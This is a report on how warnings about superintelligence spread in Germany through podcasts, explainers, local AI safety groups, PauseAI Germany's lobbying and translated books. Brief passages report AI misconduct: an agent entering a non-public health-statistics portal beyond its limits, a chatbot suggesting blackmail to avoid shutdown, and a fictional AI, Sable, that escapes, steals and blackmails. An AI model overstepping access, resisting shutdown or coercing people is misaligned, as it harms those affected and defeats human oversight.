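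Pfeiffer also describes an OpenAI agent that overstepped its limits by getting into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it could also see files that were not public. Another of his examples is about a different danger. He mentions a CNN report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had mistaken its cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons programme. People trusted a wrong answer, which could have ended very badly even though no AI had escaped control.

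Pfeiffer then asks why the heads of AI companies stir up fear of their own product. The first motive he lists is money, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to go public. This is a good reason to be careful with statements by chief executives, but it applies less well to Jacob Coxon, whom Pfeiffer also discusses. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September because he thought the companies no longer had their technology under control. The episode leans towards scepticism overall, but one host is worried and the other calm, and they weigh the warning more than they reject it.

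Eva Wolfangel, a journalist who has covered AI for more than ten years, gave a firmer rejection on 8 October 2026 as Holger Klein's guest on *Holger ruft an*, the podcast in which Übermedien had discussed the events of the summer. She thinks the leading companies tell the frightening story mainly for marketing and pretend that their systems are too powerful to stop. "That is wrong," she said, "of course we can stop them." She accused the media of repeating the companies' story and of having a weakness for dystopias. She had already discussed superintelligence in 2023 in the bpb's podcast episode *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

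However, she expects that if the companies carry on as they are, their systems will at some point hack critical infrastructure or destroy something else that people depend on. She denies that this is inevitable, because governments can ban it. Von Wendt also wants people to stop dangerous development while they still can, but the two differ on whether a system could ever become so capable that a ban would come too late. People's ability to stop today's systems does not settle this, since von Wendt is worried about later ones.

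The podcast *Dissenspflege* followed a day later. In *Gefahr oder Geschäft*, Schleidgen and Wolkenstein (2026) asked whether the warnings were a marketing trick by people such as Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They suspected that talk of danger is what makes the models interesting, because a machine that could kill everyone sounds as if it could also defeat cancer. They also discussed who would benefit from stricter regulation, and distinguished speculative scenarios from risks they consider present, such as military uses of AI and possible threats to critical infrastructure.

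They also asked whether a superintelligence might develop moral rules. This question helps a listener judge the warning more than asking who earns money from it, because it concerns what such a system would do. Most people in von Wendt's *Agentic Mess* assume the answer is yes.

Four of the six autumn items mention business interests. Suspicion of these interests predates the events of 2026. In their 2024 interview, Heil and von Wendt discussed columnist Sascha Lobo's warning that speculative future risks suit the AI companies because they distract from present ones. Von Wendt could understand why people distrusted Altman or Elon Musk, but would have preferred to debate arguments rather than motives.

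Other podcasters were more interested in the stories than in the warning. In *VZ153 KI, Dystopie und Humanismus* (2026), Gordian and Jan, the hosts of Von Zeit zu Zeit, discussed why AI is nearly always the villain in films and books. They argued that stories need conflict and that a powerful, unpredictable machine makes a good opponent. They saw films such as *Blade Runner* as warnings against human arrogance and named *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories as exceptions. Jan also suggested banning social media algorithms that push users towards hatred or conspiracy theories, and they discussed the hope that European companies such as Mistral might develop AI more ethically. The hosts explain well why the image of the dangerous machine is so familiar, but their explanation doesn't show whether real machines are dangerous, because writers would want such villains either way.

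### Science explainers

Kurzgesagt, a Munich animation studio, is probably the best-known German science explainer on YouTube. It makes films in English and also runs a German channel. Its English film *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) presents the idea that superintelligence could be the last thing people ever invent. Most of the studio's audience came for other subjects, such as black holes and the immune system, so the German channel's public subscriber count is not a measure of interest in AI.

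The Franco-German broadcaster ARTE has a short documentary called *Warum haben KI-Entwickler Angst vor der Auslöschung der Menschheit?* in its series *Warum?* ("Why?"). Other episodes explain why the floods hit Nepal so hard or why a German party has become influential. They last five or six minutes, which is very little time for an argument with four steps. The title treats the developers' fear as a given and is about the reason for it, which is easier to establish than whether they are right. In the French title, the developers fear *causing* the end of our world, while the German title mentions only their fear of human extinction and leaves open who would be to blame.

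Individual explainers can reach people far beyond their own programmes. *Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial*, an article in the tabloid Express, reports on a podcast appearance by the philosopher Richard David Precht. He sees enormous potential for danger in AI and says that one trend fills him with utter horror, but he also distances himself from "Terminator fantasies", which the headline doesn't mention. Like Wolfangel, he takes the danger seriously and dislikes the film version of it.

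### Public broadcasters

The most elaborate German production of that autumn was the second season of *Tech Bro Topia*, a podcast by the public radio station Deutschlandfunk. All six episodes appeared on 22 October 2026. The fourth, "Alle tot" ("All dead"), lasts 37 minutes. In the introduction to Deutschlandfunk's *Angst vor dem Weltuntergang* (2026), Hartwig Vens, Jaya Mirani and Philipp Schnee contrast experts who fear that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity with others who suspect that calls for a stop are just PR. They also ask which Silicon Valley ideologies shape the debate. The previous episode, Deutschlandfunk's *Wie klug ist es, unsere Existenz in die Hände einer Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), looks at the utopian and even religious ideas behind the dream of superhuman intelligence.

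According to Deutschlandradio's press release for the season, *Neue Podcast-Staffel ab dem 22. Oktober* (2026), the team interviewed Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Björn Ommer. It also spoke to critics, including Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, the historian of ideas Émile P. Torres and the philosopher of technology Anna-Verena Nosthoff. The season also covers people who organise against AI, from lobbyists for regulation to environmentalists and tech workers, and stresses how different their aims are.

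Deutschlandradio describes AI as a "techno-religious project" that some people regard as humanity's saviour and others as the gateway to the end of the world. This groups people who expect paradise with people who expect catastrophe, which may be a fair portrait of Silicon Valley. The religious comparison can explain how people came to hold these beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are false.

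The public broadcaster ARD has its own programme on AI, *Der KI-Podcast*, and one of its hosts, Fritz Espenlaub, also gives interviews as an expert. Crucitti (2026) interviewed him about human extinction for Swiss readers on 11 September, in *Wird die KI bald die Menschheit auslöschen?*. Another Swiss outlet, Südostschweiz, ran the interview two days later as *Wird KI bald die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026). Espenlaub said that the US and China were in a merciless race for the best AI, and argued that Europe should invest more in the technology and in data centres. Whatever he thinks of the chances of extinction, this advice is hard to combine with a moratorium or with von Wendt's aim of slowing the race.

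### The audience figures

Podcast figures are particularly scarce because they have commercial value. Rephonic, which sells podcast data to advertisers and prospective guests, shows its download and subscriber numbers for *Knowledge Science* only to paying customers. Its "predictive" data on listeners' age, income and political leaning are estimates.

In the English-speaking world, by contrast, ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the risks of superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views with all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, gives these figures without a source. The article includes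 a note about The Washington Post's partnership with OpenAI, so the reporting probably comes from the Post. A reporter may have added up YouTube's public view counts, or ControlAI may have supplied the figures. ControlAI has an interest in them because it credits partnerships with other channels with expanding its reach.

| Outlet or video | Figure | What it counts | Date | Origin of the figure |
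|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Olsberg's YouTube channel | 238 | Followers after a year of weekly videos | Undated | Von Wendt, in a forum comment |
| *Digitale Profis* | More than 130,000 | People learning about AI from the videos | Undated | The makers, on Golem Karrierewelt |
| *KS Pulse* | 15 | Subscribers on one podcast directory | Undated | The directory podcast.de |
| *Knowledge Science* | For paying customers only | Downloads and subscribers | Undated | Rephonic |
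| *#9vor9*, *Holger ruft an*, *Dissenspflege*, *Tech Bro Topia*, *Der KI-Podcast*, ARTE's *Warum?*, AInauten | No figure found | – | – | – |
| ControlAI's own channel (English) | Just over 8,000 | Views of all its videos in 2025 and 2026 | April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer, no source named |
| Video paid for by ControlAI (English) | 1.6 million | Views of one video from 2025 | April 2026 | As above |
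| *SciShow* episode sponsored by ControlAI (English) | 1.8 million | Views of one episode | April 2026 | As above |
| *Species* (English) | More than 300,000 | Subscribers | April 2026 | As above |
| Most successful *Species* video mentioned (English) | 10 million | Views of one video | April 2026 | The channel's maker, Drew Spartz |

Adding up the German rows would give a meaningless total, because subscribers, views and downloads measure different things. Subscriber counts include people who may have stopped watching long ago and leave out the many regular viewers who never subscribe. Views count how often a video is played, so one person can account for several. A podcast download shows only that a device has fetched a file. Many podcast apps download episodes automatically, so some may never be played.

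Two figures of the same kind can also include the same people. Someone who heard Wolfangel in the bpb's series may well have heard her again at Übermedien, and a Swiss reader could find the same interview with Espenlaub on two websites. Other figures are too low because they cover only one platform. The 15 subscribers to *KS Pulse* follow it on podcast.de, so the figure excludes anyone who listens through Spotify or Apple.

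These counts miss some of the people who have heard the warning. Pfeiffer mentions that his wife, who has little to do with AI, told him she was convinced it would destroy us all. She could have come to that view without subscribing to anything. Only a survey could show how many people have heard the warning and where. The public broadcasters run a large annual survey of media use, the ARD/ZDF media study, which Karlmeier and his guest discussed for 21 minutes, more than twice as long as the agreement on superintelligence. But that study covers media use in general, so it cannot show how many people have come across a particular argument.

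### From subscribers to viewers

Von Wendt's early figures show how little we can learn from a subscriber count. If he published 52 videos in a year and all 238 followers watched each one, they accounted for 12,376 views. That is more than ControlAI's total on its own channel, but it represents only 238 people. The real number of views from followers was certainly lower, since he had fewer followers when he started and hardly any channel gets all its subscribers to watch everything. Viewers who didn't follow him would have to be added, and nobody can work out their number from the follower count.

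A successful channel can get most of its views from people who don't subscribe to it. *Species*, an English-language channel about AI safety, has more than 300,000 subscribers, and its most successful video on record has 10 million views, or roughly 33 per subscriber. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel, told an audience in Berkeley that this video flopped at first. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found a detail in the research paper that allowed him to replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video took off. The channel and the subject hadn't changed, so the subscriber count could not have predicted either result. A typical video about AI risk does not reach 10 million views, even on this channel.

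*Species* is also an exception among specialised channels. ControlAI's experience is probably more typical of an organisation starting from nothing. One paid video got about 200 times as many views as everything on the group's own channel. Similarly, in German, if one in a hundred of the 130,000 people whom *Digitale Profis* claim to teach watched a single video about extinction, that would be 1,300 people, more than five times as many as von Wendt's channel had followers after its first year.

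American donors fund media about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to the effects of AI on society. One of them had previously made videos about romance novels. It is unclear whether anyone funds such videos in German.

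People who spread the warning through a large channel give up control over the message. Not all videos funded this way mention extinction, and some cover only how fast AI is improving. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* carried the sponsored episode, said he takes all the views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The 1.8 million views therefore don't show how many people heard a convinced advocate or changed their minds.

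A small channel can explain instrumental goals one week and answer objections the next, for a returning audience. A single episode has to start from the beginning, usually with the Terminator, and Spartz's experience suggests that the most alarming word gets the most attention. The German press knows this too. In September 2026, *Die Zeit* published a report about an AI agent that a user wants to switch off, with a headline in which the agent thinks, "That is murder." Wolfangel, who wrote the report, had harshly criticized the media's love of dystopias.

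## Which local groups, chats and campaigns exist?

Effective altruists in Switzerland and Germany were warning about superintelligence in German seven years before ChatGPT. On 12 November 2015 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, published a discussion paper called *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Adriano Mannino, the foundation's co-president, wrote it with five others, including Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy in Mainz. Much of the paper is about driverless cars, medical diagnosis and job losses, but the section on superintelligence already contains most of the argument that Karl von Wendt put to Heil in 2024. The section covers instrumental goals, and adds that a clever system would do what its makers wanted until it had found a way to stop them switching it off. *Künstliche Intelligenz* calls it quite wrong to dismiss this as science fiction, and says one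 could reasonably rate the long-term risks of AI research above those of global warming.

Their demands were mild by comparison. They wanted money for safety research, legal duties for manufacturers and an international research effort modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They also wanted ethics committees to supervise research likely to produce machines capable of suffering. They rejected a ban on all risky AI research as impractical, because the work would quickly move to countries with lower safety standards. Eight professors in Germany and Switzerland, including professors of AI in Chemnitz and Basel, endorsed the main points. The subject therefore had some academic support in German long before there was a campaign. The foundation now marks its English summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as out of date.

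### From effective altruism to AI safety groups

In Hamburg, von Wendt led a local effective altruism group's evening at a law school. The undated announcement, *What we can and must do about AI risks*, says that awareness of existential risks from AI is slowly growing in Germany and that people will ask what an ordinary person can do about them. Five people replied that they were going and two that they might.

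Organisers have since founded groups that deal only with AI safety, often without leaving effective altruism. MAIA, the Munich group, lists itself on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Aachen group's founder also helps run the effective altruism group there. Gergő (2025) invited readers of *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, a newsletter for people who build such groups, to a retreat that EA Germany held for its own organisers.

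A separate group with "AI safety" in its name doesn't have to explain that it is also for people who care about AI safety but not about effective altruism. Gergő, who worked for the European Network for AI Safety, noticed that such people often think effective altruism conferences are not for them. He tells them to come anyway, because many participants, including himself, go only to meet others in AI safety. A separate group may also get a fairer hearing from people who, like the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, see the whole debate as a product of effective altruist money.

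### An evening in Berlin

AI Safety Berlin announced its launch in Gergő's newsletter in February 2025. The organisers had no funding and did the work in their spare time. They were open to donations but were not looking for any yet.

AI Safety Berlin holds open meetups for people who work on AI safety or are curious about it, and newcomers are welcome. *AI Safety Meetup*, an event page from about early 2025, describes one evening. Doors opened at 19:15, and at 19:45 Markov, a researcher from the French safety organisation CeSIA, gave a talk on recent developments and took questions. At 20:30 anyone could make an announcement or propose a topic, and people then talked in small groups until 22:30 or later. The organisers provided snacks, offered beginners a reading list on catastrophic risks from AI, and gave the exact address only to people who had registered. The page lists 43 attendees,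 though this may include some who registered but didn't come.

In March 2025 AI Safety Berlin discussed a new paper on "emergent misalignment", in which language models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaved badly in many other situations. A newcomer could probably follow the result, but would need some background to join the discussion.

Between meetings, the group sends announcements through Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp, so people can choose an app they already use and don't have to join a conversation. It has a separate community chat for discussion. The invitations don't give membership numbers for any of these channels, and even a large number would be hard to interpret, because most people in such chats only read.

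### Other cities and Safe AI Germany

The Munich group offers research, reading and shared workspace. The Frankfurt group planned projects for April to December 2026 in which members would make explanatory videos, repeat important experiments or test AI models for safety failures. Germany also has groups in Aachen, Tübingen and the Saarland, most of them close to a university. People interested in AI safety meet in Zurich and Vienna too.

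Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) aims to connect the German groups. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who had worked for the research organisation Epoch AI, started it in January 2026 with her own money and volunteer help. Manon Kempermann, the founder of the Saarland group, took charge of the technical programme. One supporter, who had helped run AI safety courses in Germany, recalled that people had talked about a central organisation for years.

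The public launch took place on Zoom on 4 March 2026. *Launch* (2026), the announcement by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that co-hosted the event, describes an hour with a fifteen-minute introduction, three short rounds of small-group conversation, and closing notices. On its funding page, SAIGE reported 148 registrations by 2 February and 194 some time later. On LessWrong, it gave a final figure of nearly 300. That is a lot for a new organisation with no budget, but registering for a free online event takes little effort, and attendance may have been much lower.

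SAIGE's main programme is an "incubator", in which participants carry out a research project under a mentor. It follows the German university calendar, which differs from that of most other countries. For the first round, SAIGE received 69 applications from would-be mentors and had room for 22. SAIGE also has a track for professionals who want to change careers. Wang argues that Germany trains many engineers and scientists, but that hardly any go into AI safety because nobody shows them how.

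SAIGE therefore measures its success by what participants do afterwards, such as taking a job at a safety organisation, founding a new one or advising politicians without pay. Wang expects the effect to be close to zero if participants are not good enough for the leading safety programmes and go back to ordinary technology jobs. She also worried that everything depended on her. She was the only full-time member of staff for the first six months, and SAIGE had a second by autumn 2026.

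The funding page has dozens of enthusiastic comments, many of them from advisers, speakers, organisers of other groups and friends. They are better evidence that people in this field know each other than that SAIGE works. A more useful comment, from a local organiser, explains that a national body is needed because a reading group can interest someone in the subject but often cannot introduce them to an employer.

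### Why so many groups use English

The figures below come from the organisers or from event pages. The last column gives the language of the announcement or website, which is usually also the language spoken at the event.

| Group or event | Figure | What it counts | Date | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Hamburg, evening with von Wendt | 5 | People who said they were going | Undated | English |
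| AI Safety Berlin, open meetup | 43 | People listed as having attended | About early 2025 | English |
| SAIGE, online launch | Nearly 300 | Registrations | March 2026 | English |
| PauseAI Germany | 101 | Members | 19 January 2026 | German |
| PauseAI Germany, rally in Berlin | About 90 | Participants, according to the organisers | 1 November 2026 | German |
| Groups in Munich and Frankfurt | No figure found | – | – | English |
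| Groups in Zurich and Vienna | No figure found | – | – | – |

The local groups have good reasons to use English. Researchers publish in it, and the fellowships and laboratories that SAIGE's participants hope to join work in it. Many of the people involved are not native German speakers. When PauseAI Germany offered journalists interviews with a Berlin-based safety researcher, it noted that he would speak English. If the Berlin meetup switched to German, it would lose some of its most knowledgeable members. Most of the Germans who come to discuss a technical paper have already read it in English.

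English-language events disadvantage people who could follow a talk but would not risk speaking in the discussion, and people who could not follow it at all. Both groups are more likely to be older or to have left education early. This may not matter much to an organisation that recruits researchers, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to persuade town councillors, teachers or trade unionists, the people German politicians listen to. The organisers announced the Hamburg evening in English, for example, although its purpose was to work out what to tell an ordinary person in Germany about AI risks.

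Martin Milbradt, who organises groups in Berlin, asked SAIGE for resources and outreach in German. Wang agreed that outreach would need to be in German, and said that twelve volunteers were ready to translate but that larger projects would need paid staff to coordinate them.

Translation would not solve everything. Wang warns that German engineers who hear the word *Sicherheit* think of industrial safety, inspections by the TÜV (organisations that test cars and machines) or data protection. They may mistake AI safety for dull compliance work. SAIGE's answer is to start with reliability engineering, which these engineers respect, and lead them from there to the control of very advanced systems. This could work well because engineers are familiar with the problem of proving that a machine will not fail. It could also backfire if people come to hear about testing standards and find that the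 real subject is human extinction.

### PauseAI Germany

PauseAI Germany (PauseAI Deutschland) is part of the international organisation PauseAI Global. It does most of its work in German because it wants to convince voters and politicians. Its German website links to a newsletter and to Discord and WhatsApp groups.

PauseAI Germany's size and finances are unusually well documented, because groups that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government must describe themselves in a public register. The Lobbyregister entry *PauseAI Germany* (2026) dates from 28 January 2026 and was last changed on 18 August. The group had 101 members on 19 January, all individuals. The entry lists seven people who lobby for the group, including its two leaders, Benjamin Schmidt and Simon Skade, who both studied computer science. For 2025, the group reported no spending on lobbying, no paid lobbying posts, and no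 income from donations or membership fees.

These zeros are for the year before the group registered, so they don't show what it spent in 2026, when it was far more active. They also exclude the international organisation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put that organisation's total resources at under $600,000 for three years and more than 15 countries, and warned that the money would run out in October 2026. Their essay, to which Schmidt contributed, explains why the organisation focuses on recruiting ordinary citizens.

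Da Rui and Fournes ask the reader to imagine an expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament. The expert convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters have ever written to her about AI. Something similar happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the organisers but asked for more public support. A better briefing would not have helped. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that politicians need to see a group of voters who care about the subject and will remember it at the next election.

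They expect this to produce results suddenly, because some event may one day briefly make a treaty possible, and only a movement that already exists could use the opportunity. They admit that a movement cannot bring about a pause alone. Experts would also have to agree that a pause is the responsible course, and somebody would have to work out the technical rules in advance.

Size matters a lot under this theory, because a group that claims to speak for concerned voters needs many followers, while an expert can influence a minister without any. The German branch has only 101 members in a country of more than 80 million. Perhaps for this reason, it also does much of what da Rui and Fournes regard as other organisations' work. They say that briefing politicians is not the core of PauseAI's role, but the register lists direct contact with members of parliament first among the German group's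 activities, followed by comments on draft laws.

### What the group demands

The group has registered one political project, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). It wants international law to prohibit the development of superintelligence. States could lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. The group also asks for four specific measures:

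- an international AI safety authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that approves training runs and assesses safety
- technical thresholds above which developers need approval
- independent safety tests before a system goes into use
- international methods of checking that everyone complies

The comparison with the IAEA understates the power of PauseAI's proposed authority. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants and checks that nobody diverts material for weapons, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may be built. PauseAI's authority would decide whether a company may train a model. States would have to accept this much greater transfer of power while they regard AI as a matter of national advantage.

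The thresholds are just as important, because a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't solve the problem von Wendt raises, that nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. A threshold lets the authority act before training starts, but it also stops some systems that would have been harmless. At rallies the group asks for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems until safety and democratic control can be guaranteed, which could affect models that companies are training now. The ban and the pause overlap, but a politician might well accept one and reject the other.

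Mannino and his co-authors rejected a ban in 2015 because they expected research to move abroad. An international treaty is meant to prevent that, and PauseAI wants to forbid only the most advanced risky research. But the objection applies until the countries with the leading laboratories join. PauseAI wants Germany to begin together with other EU states and partners such as Britain, while most of these laboratories are in the United States and China.

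### Red lines and bans

The group's greatest success so far is an appeal for an AI safety agreement, addressed to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was signed by 153 professors, including Peter Scholze, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. PauseAI UK traces the appeal back to a conference in London in June 2025, where about 60 volunteers from various countries learned how to organise campaigns and the Germans gained new energy. Academic support has grown since Mannino's paper, which eight professors backed. A mathematician's signature doesn't prove expertise in AI, but it makes the signatories harder to dismiss as cranks. The 153 professors do not necessarily support the ban in the lobby register, even though the same group organised both.

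The statements on the group's website can cause a similar confusion. In March 2026 its home page, PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, called for an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Alongside quotations in English, it displayed three in German that read like answers from politicians. One speaker supports initiatives that define red lines for AI, outlaw autonomous weapons and create global safety standards. Another wants binding international agreements so that states do not race to build the most capable AI. The third wants red lines for particular applications, such as weapons without real human control, mass manipulation of behaviour, and systems whose design makes them uncontrollable.

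None of them calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A red line may forbid one application of AI and still leave companies free to build ever more capable models. The phrase about uncontrollable systems comes closest to PauseAI's position, since PauseAI would say that any superintelligence built today would be uncontrollable. But a politician could sign the same sentence and believe that engineers will solve the problem in time. Von Wendt also uses the term "red lines", but for limits on what an AI may be capable of, so the term covers quite different demands.

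Members of the government have been similarly careful. According to PauseAI Deutschland's press release *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration on the control of the most advanced AI models at the United Nations in September. Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, proposed an international supervisory authority modelled on the IAEA. This matches one of PauseAI's four measures, at least in name, but such an authority could supervise the development of superintelligence without forbidding it. In a speech in Beijing, President Frank-Walter Steinmeier asked how people could set limits to a technology before it set limits to them. PauseAI uses all three as arguments for a treaty, and it is fair to hold politicians to their words, though none of these is a promise to ban anything.

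In April 2026, one German politician, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves, was listed as a supporter of a ban on superintelligence. His was the only name on the German version of *Campaign Statement*, a campaign page by ControlAI, the British group that pays YouTubers to cover superintelligence. On the page, which is in English, ControlAI first says that Germans need protection from superintelligence, then demands that Canada negotiate a prohibition, and later invites members of the House of Lords to add their names. ControlAI had evidently copied the text from its campaigns in other countries, so it is difficult to tell exactly what Mieves agreed to.

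PauseAI says it has been in contact with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January 2026. The Bundestag has 630 members, so this is about one in six. PauseAI doesn't specify in its press release whether "contact" means a meeting or an exchange of emails, or how many offices were sympathetic.

### Petitions and rallies since August 2026

In August 2026, the campaigning organisation WeMove Europe started a German-language petition to the EU, *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026) ("AI should serve us, not the tech billionaires!"), after AI systems had, by WeMove's count, broken out of human control three times within a few weeks. The petition asks for a halt to the development of dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent assessors that the systems are safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. It also demands stricter protection of personal data and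 wants companies to be liable for the damage their systems cause. It blames a handful of billionaires who earn fortunes while everyone else lives with the consequences. The petition can attract people whom a group focused on extinction risk would not reach, such as someone who is angry at Meta but has never heard of the alignment problem.

PauseAI held a rally in Berlin in mid-September, just after the heads of large AI companies warned of superintelligence. In *PauseAI* (2026), the local newspaper Walsroder Zeitung called the rally one of the first of its kind in Germany and asked in the headline why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets.

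The newspaper also wrote about Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. As a student he had thought superintelligence was possible, but at least fifty years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. ChatGPT made him less confident. About two years ago he worked with AlphaFold 3, von Wendt's favourite example of harmless specialised AI, and saw how fast the whole field was moving. The danger suddenly seemed close. Like von Wendt, he explains his fear with Goethe's *Zauberlehrling*.

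On 1 November, the day before the government's annual digital summit, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate with signs and music. Schmidt said that the group was not against technology. Von Wendt, who also favours a moratorium, said that the real problem was not AI but human stupidity, such as racing to build something nobody can control. By then PauseAI Deutschland had 15 local groups. It had not published a new membership figure, but if it still had 101 members, each group would have had about seven on average.

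Ninety people is a small crowd for Berlin, although PauseAI's London protest, which da Rui and Fournes called the largest AI safety protest to date, drew only 300. The timing should have helped, after a summer of incidents and weeks of warnings in the media. Possibly many people were worried but saw no point in demonstrating against companies in California. Da Rui and Fournes regard this fatalism as one of the main obstacles, because if everyone believes the AI race is unstoppable, nobody will stop it. Members of several parties had introduced a bill in the British House of Commons on 8 September to ban superintelligence. PauseAI knew of nothing comparable in the Bundestag.

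## How much of the German material comes from English?

PauseAI Germany's main demand comes from an English text. The group's two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence, scientific agreement and public support, also appear in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an appeal with more than 130,000 signatures. PauseAI quotes the appeal in English on its German home page, where six of the nine quotations are in English, including one from Stephen Hawking. The group also recommends a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California as a possible solution.

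German material depends on English in five ways, some much easier to spot than others. Some books are translations, and some foreign videos have German subtitles, dubbing or transcripts. Adaptations retell an English argument or story without translating a particular text. Some German texts cite only English-speaking authorities, and some German coverage exists only because something happened in America. A translated book has the translator's name on its title page, but a member of the Bundestag who reads a demand in the lobby register will probably not notice that it depends on English material.

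### Translated books

The German publisher Suhrkamp brought out Jan-Erik Strasser's translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, the same year Oxford University Press published the original. Booksellers and reviewers sometimes date the German edition to 2016, but the ebook of Bostrom (2014), *Superintelligenz*, has 2014 in its imprint. The English subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", became "Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution" ("scenarios of a coming revolution"), which doesn't mention dangers. The description of Bostrom (2016), a later hardcover edition, does mention them, and stresses the book's political message that people must act together before the genie is out of the bottle, "also jetzt!" ("so now!"). German readers could buy the best-known book on the subject eight years before ChatGPT, so if few people in Germany took the risk seriously in those years, a missing translation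 was not the reason.

Shorter texts took longer to appear in German. Bostrom's essay on preventing existential risks came out in English in 2013 and in German in 2018, in *Die Zukunft der Menschheit*, Suhrkamp's collection of six Bostrom essays. Rosengrün (2020) reviewed the collection in a German philosophy journal. Three of the other essays are about human enhancement and becoming posthuman, and one is about whether we live in a computer simulation. Someone who first came across existential risk in this book could easily mistake it for part of Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future, although the argument about AI does not depend on those hopes.

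Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who both work at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in English on 16 September 2025. Droemer published the German edition under the English title. Its exact publication date is hard to establish, but Linß (2026) reviewed it as a new book on 28 September 2026, in a piece titled *Maschine gegen Mensch* for the Catholic news agency KNA.

Droemer describes Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a wake-up call from a pioneer of AI safety research. It stresses that an uncontrolled superintelligence will never share human values, that conventional regulation is bound to fail, and that only an immediate stop can secure humanity's future. It also recommends the book to people interested in AI ethics and *Technologiekritik* (the critique of technology), which places it among subjects German readers already know. KNA, by contrast,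 introduced the review by saying that the book supplies arguments for more regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty between the major powers, which can be called regulation, but a reader of KNA's introduction would expect something much milder.

Linß retells the book's extinction scenario, in which a fictional AI called Sable secretly develops peculiar traits, spreads through company networks after its makers release it, and pays for more chips through cryptocurrency theft and blackmail. It eventually brings about research into viruses that people are powerless against. Linß finds this disturbingly realistic, and emphasises that the authors, unlike others, expect an AI to turn against people deliberately because people would try to restrict it. In a German transcript of an interview, Soares instead emphasises that people would die as a side effect, because the AI would be completely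 indifferent to them. The two explanations are compatible, since an indifferent machine could still remove people who got in its way, but a German reader who knows only one of these texts gets only part of the argument.

### From *System Update* to a German transcript

The transcript is of Lee Fang's interview with Soares, which the American programme *System Update* put on YouTube on 19 September 2025, three days after the book came out. acTVism Munich's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) followed on 14 October as part of the outlet's "import program", through which it republishes material that it thinks other media don't cover enough. It does not necessarily share the views expressed. Republishing a video is cheap and fairly quick, and it lets Soares make his case at length, which he could not do in a two-minute news item.

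acTVism's caution about the transcript's wording is justified. The transcript assigns two consecutive speeches to Fang, although the second is clearly Soares's answer. Elsewhere, an AI wants to pass a "Parent-Test", which makes no sense in either language. A subtler problem is the phrase *staatliche Regulierung*. Soares almost certainly means regulation by American states such as Illinois, but in German *staatlich* refers to government at any level. He also explains that companies grow an AI without designing its drives, and the transcript translates "grown" as *gezüchtet*. This fits in the sense of growing bacteria in a laboratory, but the word is also used for breeding dogs and roses for chosen traits, whereas Soares's point is that nobody chose the AI's drives.

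Many of the examples are American. Fang cites the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on election spending and the political funds known as Super PACs to suggest how an AI might buy influence. A German viewer can follow this, but may conclude that the danger lies in American campaign finance. Soares's comparison with leaded petrol works much better abroad, since Germans drove on it too. Some people warned against lead in the 1920s, manufacturers went ahead anyway, and governments banned it only after it had harmed a great many children. Soares argues that nobody would get a second attempt with superintelligence.

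### Adaptations and borrowed authorities

The scenario *AI 2027* seems to have no complete German translation. FU Berlin offers a short German summary, followed by the original in English. The summary describes the two possible futures as a dramatic race for supremacy in AI and a more cooperative alternative. The word "dramatic" hardly conveys that the race in the original ends with an AI killing almost everyone. A student who wants to know how the scenario reaches that ending has to read English. It is unclear whether any of the standard introductory courses on AI safety exists in German.

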